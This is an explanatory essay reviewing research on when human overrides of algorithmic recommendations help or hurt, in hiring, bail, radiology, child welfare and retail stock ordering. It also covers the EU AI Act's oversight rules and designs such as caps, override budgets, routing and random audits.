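Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. These firms constantly struggle to keep staff. Half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers had previously predicted success in the job. Recruiters saw the ratings but could still hire anyone.

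A recruiter with few green applicants has to hire some yellow ones, so counting yellow hires alone would overstate her overrides. Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the one with the worse rating and passed over the one with the better rating. They divided that count by the largest number of such pairs she could have produced. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and she hires three greens and two yellows. She passed over seven greens for each yellow hire, which makes 14 pairs. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so her exception rate is 28%. The average in the study was 22%.

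Recruiters who overrode a hiring test more often chose people who left sooner. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those with an override rate about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less where recruiters often overrode it. Introducing it made jobs last about a quarter longer at a location with an average override rate, but only about 9% longer at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher.

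A recruiter might make many exceptions because her green applicants happen to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues compared the applicants a recruiter chose first with those she passed over who were hired in a later month. If her exceptions were well judged, the people she chose first should have stayed longer, but they didn't. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

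The records don't show job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned the job down. This explanation is less likely because the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Recruiters might also have chosen people they expected to leave sooner but work faster. But among the quarter or so of hires with data on output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

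Nobody randomised the right to make exceptions, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a firm banned them. A recruiter who makes only two exceptions a year may make good ones. Recruiters also had little chance to improve, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired and so rarely saw which of their hunches were right. And the jobs involved no teamwork, a skill an interviewer might assess better than a questionnaire does.

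### Comparing judges with an algorithm

A bail judge can disagree with an algorithm in two ways. She may think it ranks defendants' risk incorrectly, or she may accept the ranking but want to release more or fewer people. Only the first kind of disagreement reflects how well she predicts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

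One study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges released more than half of those defendants and detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing.

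The comparison is incomplete because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. The researchers could estimate this because defendants went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working similar shifts saw similar people. Some judges released almost everyone with a low risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is roughly the rate a court would see if it released that whole group. For each of a range of risk scores, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

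The table compares three policies. The last column multiplies the other two.

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges' decisions | 83% | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Algorithm's recommendations | 84% | 13.8% | 11.6 |
| Releasing everyone | 100% | 14.7% | 14.7 |

The people the judges released had a higher rate of misconduct than defendants as a whole, so the judges as a group did worse than if they had chosen whom to detain by lottery. Detaining people still reduced total misconduct, because people in jail can't miss court or commit new crimes outside.

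At their existing release rates, judges raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a random choice. The 69% estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is firmer, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about the remaining defendants.

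These judges mostly made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. They had much less private information than a judge who has sat through a trial, so the result is probably weak evidence about trials.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. This seems to reflect skill, because a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

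The data were too noisy to rate each judge reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. The only difference that stood out was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

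Both groups also used the information in the risk score in much the same way. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically. The real judges in the better group did better than their model, while those in the worse group did worse than theirs. So the difference between the groups appears to come from how they used information in the file that the algorithm didn't have.

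The weaker judges were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither factor predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, even though the file had no information on what a defendant could afford. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

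Other people's cases also influenced the weaker judges' decisions. After these judges handled the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested. The better judges' release rates hardly changed. A planner who cuts every forecast after one bad week makes a similar mistake, but the judges' mistake harms defendants who had no part in the earlier case.

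### What other courts show

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews several other bail studies, which disagree about how well algorithms do. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated an algorithm that could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The judges in that study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and were especially likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor. But when Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, he estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, a lower bound far below 90%.

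*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports on a randomised trial in Wisconsin of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use to score defendants based on their age and criminal history. Judges made wrong decisions about equally often with and without the score, and following its recommendations automatically would have tended to produce more errors.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict between the Wisconsin analysis and Angelova and colleagues, who let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin analysis used the algorithm's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail more often than the judges did, so each unnecessary bail recommendation counted as an error. Each jurisdiction decides how to turn the scores into recommendations, so a harsh recommendation may reflect local policy more than a bad prediction.

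In Utah the same score was more lenient than the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed a trial with nearly 10,000 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files and saw the score for a random half of defendants. When judges couldn't see the score, they set cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. When they could see it, they did so in 46.1%. Seeing the score therefore reduced the share of release recommendations that judges went against from about 80% to 72%.

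Imai and colleagues warn that raw rearrest rates can't settle whether these overrides were right. In the group without the score, 14.0% of the people given cash bail against a release recommendation were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those for whom the judge's decision and the score both favored release. The judges may have spotted real risks, or bail itself may have made rearrest more likely, for example by causing someone to lose a job.

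### Doctors who see the same evidence as the machine

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Angelova and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the predictions did not lead to more correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. The predictions tended to help when the AI's confidence was high and to hurt when it was low.

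Agarwal and colleagues blame two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as separate evidence even though both came largely from the same image. A simple calculation shows how someone can make both errors at once.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by nine, making them 1 to 1, or 50%. The radiologist sees the shadow, and the AI then flags the patient. If she treated the flag as independent evidence of equal strength, she would multiply the odds by nine again and reach 90%. She doesn't quite trust the AI, so she multiplies them by three instead and settles on 75%.

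Her estimate is too high if the AI only noticed the same shadow she did, because the right answer was still 50%, and too low if it found something she missed, which would make the right answer 90%. No fixed amount of trust in the AI would be right in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it would usually be better to give each case to either the doctor or the AI than to have the doctor decide with the AI's help.

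Evidence on medical guidelines, which are simpler than algorithms but raise the same question, is also mixed. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no justification in measurable differences between patients. Many physicians did no better than chance. Yet Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients. Some of these departures are probably sensible, because doctors have both the knowledge and the motive to choose well for themselves and their families.

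### Catching faulty scores, and missing them

The best-known case of people correcting an algorithm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. As Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a score that didn't fit what they had learned probably looked suspicious.

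Staff in the same county also narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Lee and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the gap would have been 20% under the algorithm alone but was 9% with staff decisions. The smaller gap doesn't show whether the decisions became more accurate.

People can also let the worst recommendations through. In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants who could adjust a recommendation before it took effect were less likely to do so when it was among the least accurate. If that is typical, a company's staff could correct the algorithm every day and still miss its biggest mistakes.

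The difference may depend on whether the person has anything to check the recommendation against. If software that normally orders 100 units suddenly orders 1,000, an employee who knows the shop will notice. But if the shop needs 300 one week because of a festival she hasn't heard about, and the software orders the usual 100, she will see nothing wrong. A recommendation can be very inaccurate without looking unusual, which makes the error harder to catch.

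Experts with plenty of other evidence may pay little attention to a score. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. By giving the score little weight, the officers protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between the two models, but a much better model would not have improved their decisions either.

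### When the person is not trying to be accurate

All of these studies measure overrides against a recorded outcome, such as rearrest or how long a hire stays in the job. A judge may care about other things. If she releases a father because his children would otherwise go into care, knowing that he is slightly more likely than average to miss his court date, her decision looks like a bad prediction in the data.

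Lawyers and philosophers also give reasons unrelated to accuracy for wanting a person to decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that we may see human decisions as morally better and more legitimate than a rule's, and may want judges to use morally relevant facts that no algorithm has. Recht makes a related point when he objects to judging decisions by their average results.

Angelova and colleagues have a fairly good reply to the objection that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct, at least for bail in the city they studied. The law there required judges to consider only misconduct, so a judge who pursued other aims was going beyond her job, even if her motives were kind. The comparison also holds the release rate fixed, so a merciful judge doesn't look less accurate just because she releases more people.

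The researchers then tested several aims that judges might have had. Counting only violent crime, in case judges worried more about it than about missed court dates, gave similar results. When each offence was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also considered whether judges had given up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. In every group defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

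It is also hard to see what aim would lead a judge to detain more people because a stranger had committed a crime, so the extra detentions look like plain error.

These tests can only cover aims that leave some trace in the records. They would miss a judge who favoured people caring for a sick parent, because such people are spread across every race, age and type of charge. The reply is also much weaker at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, so this probably reduced accuracy somewhat. But many people think the young are also less to blame, and a judge who shares that view gave the sentence she intended.

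The same study shows why courts can't simply excuse overrides on the grounds that judges have aims the algorithm doesn't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also departed from the advice in favour of people who were married or employed, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. If nobody asks judges to explain their overrides, mercy towards a teenager and prejudice against a Black defendant look the same in the file. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation and set harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

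One approach is to state how much each aim is worth. Imai and colleagues do this for the Utah trial by assigning weights to the harm from cash bail and from new crimes, and adding a penalty for imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Suppose a judge sets bail for 100 people against the recommendation. Bail reduces the number who would commit a crime from 20 to 14, so her overrides prevent six crimes. If setting bail for one person does a twentieth as much harm as a crime, setting it for all 100 does as much harm as five crimes, and the overrides are worth making. If it does a tenth as much, the total equals the harm from ten crimes and the overrides are not worth making, even though her predictions are the same.

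In the real data, too, whether judges decided better with or without the score depended on these values. The more harm people attribute to cash bail, the better the score looks, because it led judges to use bail less. A court that disagrees about the values can't settle the question by collecting more data on rearrests.

Employers face a milder version of the problem. A recruiter may turn down an applicant rated green because he was rude to the receptionist, which matters to the firm but may not affect how long he would stay. Hoffman and colleagues could measure only how long people stayed and how fast they worked. Even at a retailer, a manager might keep a slow-selling baby formula in stock because no other shop in town carries it.

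### The legal power to override

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" systems. These include tools for recruitment and some tools for courts and the police, but not ordinary software for prices or stock. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, ignore or reverse its output in any particular case, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

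The Act passed in 2024, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and the courts.

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies like this one in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. Article 14 can require that an overseer is able to reverse a bad output and is aware of her own tendency to defer, but that doesn't ensure she will recognise which outputs are bad. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges couldn't, even with a long-running system and full freedom to override. Green also thinks that the rules can do harm, because a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person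 in charge of it, who then takes the blame for failures instead of the agency that bought the system.

He proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works. For a hiring tool, this could mean testing beforehand whether recruiters' exceptions lead to better hires, which would be much harder than just letting recruiters override the tool.

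Green's argument can be taken too far. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did catch faulty scores, and a ban on overrides would have left those scores uncorrected. About one judge in ten also improved on the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in the research on courts that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, and so far judges have more often ignored them.

Even an official who has the power to override may be afraid to use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who suffers an extra penalty if she releases someone against advice and it goes wrong. Let the cost of jailing a harmless person be *c*₁, the cost of releasing someone who then offends be *c*₂, and the extra blame be Δ. After a recommendation to detain, she releases the defendant only if she thinks his risk is no more than

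$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2+\Delta}$$

If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If blame adds 5 to *c*₂, her limit falls to 10%. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15% after considering the algorithm's advice and everything she knows about him, she keeps him in jail to protect herself. The court then loses the private information she was there to provide.

Algorithmic recommendations seem to influence judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is because the recommendation changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on official advice has an excuse if that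 person commits a crime.

There is still a good case for human oversight even if people are no more accurate than algorithms. Someone who loses a job or their freedom should be able to find out who made the decision, ask for the reasons and appeal to a person with the power to change it. Unlike an algorithm, a named official can be held accountable for a decision and dismissed over it, and an appeal court can examine the official's written reasons.

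Accountability doesn't by itself make people better at overriding. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that elected judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a vote. The judges returned to their usual pattern soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Voters could punish a judge for releasing someone who then committed a crime, but they wouldn't hear about the people she had jailed unnecessarily. To hold judges accountable for both kinds of mistake, a court has to estimate the number of unnecessary detentions itself, for example by comparing judges who see similar defendants, as the bail researchers did.

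## Which limits on discretion keep the useful overrides?

Some judges beat the algorithm and some planners' changes improve forecasts, so banning overrides would lose useful knowledge along with the mistakes. Paying people a share of profit removes one cause of bad overrides, but they can still misjudge demand. Structured discretion is meant to separate the good overrides from the bad. A company can limit the size or number of overrides, ask workers for what they know and let the algorithm do the calculation, change what information workers get from the algorithm, or decide in advance who handles which cases.

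### Why a cap can beat both freedom and automation

Suppose the right order for a product is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 160 units. The software can't predict it more precisely, so it recommends the average, 110. The manager knows the right number but always orders 20 units more, because she is paid for sales. The mean squared error is 833 if the shop ignores her and 20² = 400 if it lets her decide.

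If she can order any amount up to 140, the cap binds when the right order is 120 or more. The right order averages 140 in those cases, so 140 is the best single quantity the shop could choose for them. Below the cap, her orders still reflect both her knowledge and her bias. The mean squared error falls to 293.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, use the general formula for this case. If *m* is the worker's bias as a fraction of the range of possible decisions, and *m* is below one half, the losses are

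$$\text{freedom: } m^2\qquad\text{automation: }\tfrac{1}{12}\qquad\text{best cap: } m^2-\tfrac43 m^3$$

The cap always gives a smaller error than full discretion, and it can make a worker's overrides worth using when they otherwise wouldn't be. If her bias is 30 units, full discretion gives an error of 900, which is worse than the 833 from ignoring her, but a cap at 130 reduces the error to 540.

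Economists call it interval delegation when a worker may choose any decision within a set range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, looked for the best set of decisions to allow when the organisation can't make the worker's pay depend on her choice. They found that an interval is best if her preferences are close enough to the organisation's.

To set the cap at 140, the shop had to know both the manager's bias and how often each level of demand occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that knows the bias but not how likely each situation is, so it tries to limit its worst possible loss. A fixed cap does not reduce that loss, because if the right order is 60, the manager still orders 80, and the worst squared error is still 400. The best rule always allows a default order, forbids small increases above it, and allows larger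 ones within limits that the company draws at random. Forbidding small increases stops her from ordering slightly more when there is little reason to. With a bias of 20 units, this complex rule reduces the worst squared error only from 400 to about 393, but with a bias of 50 it reduces it from 2,500 to about 1,665.

These models assume that the worker knows the right answer and wants a different one. A cap is riskier when she wants the right answer but is sometimes mistaken. If roadworks will halve demand from 100 to 50, a 10% cap prevents her from ordering fewer than 90, but it doesn't stop a planner from fiddling with forecasts by 3%. At the manufacturers that Fildes and colleagues studied, a tight cap would have blocked many large changes, which were right more often than small ones. A limit on increases alone would probably have suited those companies better.

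### What a little control does for acceptance

Caps might also make people more willing to use an algorithm at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. They knew that the model missed by 17.5 points on average.

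In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. When they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% chose it. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. More did when they could, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of those who could move its forecasts by up to 10 points, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2.

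A third experiment tested whether people would still accept a cap after learning how accurate their forecasts had been. Participants made ten forecasts with an assigned method, saw their average error, and chose a method for ten more. People with a 10-point cap were about as satisfied as people with no limit. In the second round, those who chose capped adjustments missed by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited ones. People who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2, so the capped adjustments did no detectable harm. Letting participants pick their own method could bias this comparison, but the researchers randomly chose whether to offer each person capped or unlimited adjustments, and people offered the capped version did better overall.

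The participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had no private information for a cap to exclude. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. The experiments show that a cap can be an easy way to win acceptance, at least among students and online volunteers.

Limiting the number of changes people can make leads to larger changes than limiting their size. In the first experiment, people who could change ten forecasts moved each one by an average of about 10.6 points, while people with the size cap moved theirs by 4.7. A limit on number therefore allows the large corrections needed for events like the roadworks, but it also allows very large mistakes.

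### Rationing overrides

A company that limits the number of overrides gives each worker a budget, and she has to decide when to spend it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a worker with *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period she sees how much an override would gain. She should use one only if the gain is at least what the override would be worth if she kept it:

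$$\text{threshold}=V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

Here *V* is the total she can expect to achieve, τ is the number of periods left including this one, and *k* is the number of overrides left.

Suppose a buyer can use only one override in two weeks. Each week there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain £10 and a 25% chance that it would gain £50. An override saved for the second week is worth £15 on average, so in the first week she should use it for a £50 gain but not for a £10 one. Her expected total gain is then £23.75, compared with £30 if she could override in both weeks.

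In this model a budget can never help, because the worker always sees the true gain. It can help if she makes mistakes. Suppose that in weeks with nothing to gain, she thinks an override would gain £10 when it would actually lose £20. With no limit, her overrides now gain an average of only £10 in total over the two weeks. With a budget of one override, she still uses it in the first week only if there is £50 to gain, and her average total is £16.25. The budget works because she can tell her best ideas from her ordinary ones. If she couldn't, it would block good and bad overrides alike.

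The example also shows how a budget can fail. In the last week, an unused override has no future value, so she uses it on anything that looks like a gain, even if it isn't one. A retailer that renews quotas monthly should expect some bad overrides near the end of each month.

Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, for many common distributions, doubling every gain doesn't change how often the worker should override, because the threshold doubles too. How often she should override depends on how unequal the gains are. She should wait for the best overrides if a few are worth far more than the rest, and use her overrides more evenly if most are worth about the same. A budget therefore suits work with rare emergencies only if people are patient enough to save overrides for them. In an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 39% of those who could change ten forecasts changed all ten,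 which is a small hint that people don't always use every override they have.

The budget study used records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no algorithm at the time, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household and counted any placement that differed from its prediction as an override. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would deny it to a household that normally got it were 19% lower. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

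This fits the idea that people ration their exceptions, but staffing could also explain the Monday pattern, and any sensible caseworker would fill empty rooms anyway. Nobody in St. Louis had a quota, and the researchers didn't measure whether the overrides helped, so the case for a budget on overrides is theoretical.

### Asking what the worker knows

A company can ask the worker a narrower question instead of limiting her answer. Suppose software predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes, and the surgeon predicts 150. She knows that the patient has scar tissue, which will add 10 minutes and isn't in the software's data. She adds the other 20 for the patient's age and weight, which the software already uses and probably weighs better. If the hospital uses her forecast, it gets the mistaken 20 minutes along with the useful 10. If it asks only how much to change the prediction for information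 the software doesn't have, she answers 10 minutes, and the hospital plans for 130.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) developed this approach in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022), the 2021 paper applies it to predicting how long operations take and recommends giving the algorithm a person's adjustment as an input instead of her direct forecast. The algorithm can then learn how much weight to give her adjustments. If operations usually run 5 minutes longer than predicted when she adds 10 minutes, it can halve her adjustment.

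The hospital needs a record of past adjustments and outcomes, and the surgeon needs to know what the software already includes. If it already accounts for the scar tissue and she doesn't know that, she will count it twice. The method also assumes honest answers, so it would not stop a salesperson from giving a low forecast when that forecast sets her target.

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, use human judgement to train the forecasting model. In their method, human-guided learning, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts how much weight it gives to the person's judgement and to its own predictions. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, the method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their forecasts statistically, averaging the human and algorithmic forecasts, or using the person's forecast as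 an ordinary input. It performed about as well as another recent method, integrative judgment learning, and sometimes better.

When a company uses past results to decide how much weight to give a planner's judgement, she keeps her influence only as long as her judgement helps. But the company needs enough history to learn the weights, and a new planner has none. The weights should also differ between kinds of product, because a single weight would repeat the mistake of people who averaged their own estimate with the algorithm's whether or not they knew anything it didn't.

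Using workers' knowledge in the algorithm can also make them more willing to follow it. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers which drinks to stock. Although the workers were paid to increase sales, on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they said this was because of the extra work, and high-performing workers were more likely to ignore the advice.

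Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how well new drinks would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Workers became more willing to follow the advice, and this time high performers were more likely than others to follow it. The effects on sales largely matched those on which drinks workers stocked.

It is sensible to let people set starting values because their opinions matter most before the software has other data, and the influence of those opinions can fade as data arrive. Suppose a worker expects a new iced tea to sell 30 cans a week, and the software gives that guess the same weight as two weeks of sales data. If the tea sells 20 cans a week, the software's estimate is 25 after two weeks and about 22 after eight.

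The workers may have accepted the algorithm because they thought its advice had improved, or because they liked being asked for their opinions. If they mostly liked being asked, a company could win acceptance by collecting opinions that barely affect the result, until the workers noticed. Following the advice also still took extra work. Kawaguchi found that when workers did adopt the algorithm, they avoided using it on busy machines, perhaps because changing the drinks there took more effort.

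### Changing what the algorithm tells people

Most software recommends the plan that would be best if people followed every step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead calculate the best recommendation for people who follow only some of the advice. In their model, the worker follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what she did before:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{recommended}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{usual}}$$

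For example, a lean stock plan might earn £100 if the manager accepts Friday's delivery and lose £200 if she cancels it, while a plan with more spare stock earns £60 either way. The lean plan is better only if

$$100\,\theta-200\,(1-\theta)>60\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta>87\%$$

If the manager follows the software's advice on 80% of deliveries, the software should recommend the safer plan. The best recommendation stays the same over a range of θ, the share of advice the manager follows, and then switches. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of θ unless it is close to a switching point. The company also has to know what people do when they ignore the advice. If it has both right, the new recommendations should never do worse than the old practice.

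So far, the evidence for the full method comes from simulations. Alibaba's box-packing experiment tested a simpler version, in which the software changed its instruction only when the packer was more likely than not to overrule it. The software could also lock in a habit that should change. If the manager cancels deliveries because she misunderstands the schedule, explaining the schedule to her would be better than permanently holding more stock.

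Another option is to give the worker facts instead of a recommendation. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies software that picks a few facts about each case for a busy person to read. A planner might see only that a rival has closed and that the forecast already includes next week's discount. She can check both facts and combine them with what she knows.

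Choosing which facts to show is difficult because a reader who asks why those facts were chosen could infer that anything missing was unremarkable, while one who doesn't ask will judge only by what is on the screen. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for the first kind of reader can work extremely badly for the second, and they recommend designing for the second.

They simulated such readers using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Picking up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It even beat showing all 43 facts other than the price. A reader may combine extra facts badly, so software sometimes does better to leave one out. However, the algorithm seems to have had the price when it picked the facts, and a real tool would have to predict it. The study also didn't test people, and a planner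 who discovers that the software hides facts from her may stop trusting it.

### Working with a language model on stock orders

Large language models can give reasons for their recommendations and read information that ordinary stock software doesn't use. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much authority people should keep when they work with such a model. In a classroom experiment, 69 people managed stock in up to three games based on real fashion sales, with a different arrangement in each. The score is profit as a share of what a player would have earned by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock.

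| Who made the order | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Standard stock software | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the software's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the software's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People did best when they had the final say and could read the language model's reasons. Restricting them to occasional guidance removed the benefit. They seem to have helped most when something unusual happened. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the standard software still counted them as on their way. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and people then ordered more than it recommended. In a game about ordering a blazer, they ordered less than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

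The average could have risen because weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it. To check, Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores. Suppose 80% of people would score below some level even if they got the better of their own score and the model's, but only 50% score below it when they work with the model. At least 30% must then have scored higher with the model than either they or the model would have alone. In the three games, this minimum share was estimated at between 30% and 60%, although the uncertainty was large.

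These players managed one product at a time and always learned the true demand, even when they had run out of stock, but a buyer with thousands of products has neither advantage. The model was Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger one might catch the lost orders itself or make better use of people's guidance. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that less discretion is always safer.

### Routing and filtering

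A company can save people's attention by routing, or deciding in advance which cases they handle. The car-parts trials suggest sending new and high-value products to merchants and leaving established, low-value ones to the algorithm. Neither trial assigned products this way from the start, so the gain from routing is an estimate made after the fact.

According to Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, an organisation should let someone with private information and different goals make a yes-or-no decision only if it would make the same choice knowing what that person knows. This condition might hold for a buyer who hears that a part is about to be discontinued, but it would not hold for one who rejects parts because the shop owner dislikes holding stock.

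The routing rule shouldn't force people to change every case they receive. That requirement may be what went wrong with new products in Revilla and colleagues' experiment. The rule also needs an exception for established products whose circumstances change, for example when a rival opens across the street.

A filter lets people propose any override and then screens each one. It can use the direction and size of the change, the age of the product, the reason given and the worker's record. Zalando could rank price changes by their forecast profit, and in a simulation, a supermarket filter blocked cuts after a recent stockout.

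Using the software's own forecast to screen overrides can block the useful ones. If the software forecasts sales of 100 units and the employee orders 50 because of the roadworks, her order will lose money according to that forecast. The more her override relies on information missing from the forecast, the worse it will look. A filter should therefore be based on the results of similar past overrides, which requires knowing what would have happened without them.

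### How to audit overrides at random

A company can find out by blocking a random share of proposed overrides, as Zalando did. The test should last longer than Zalando's two weeks so that it includes later markdowns. The company might carry out 80% of the proposals and use the algorithm's recommendation for the other 20%, exempting overrides for product recalls and safety problems. It should also record who proposed each override and why, so that it can compare different types.

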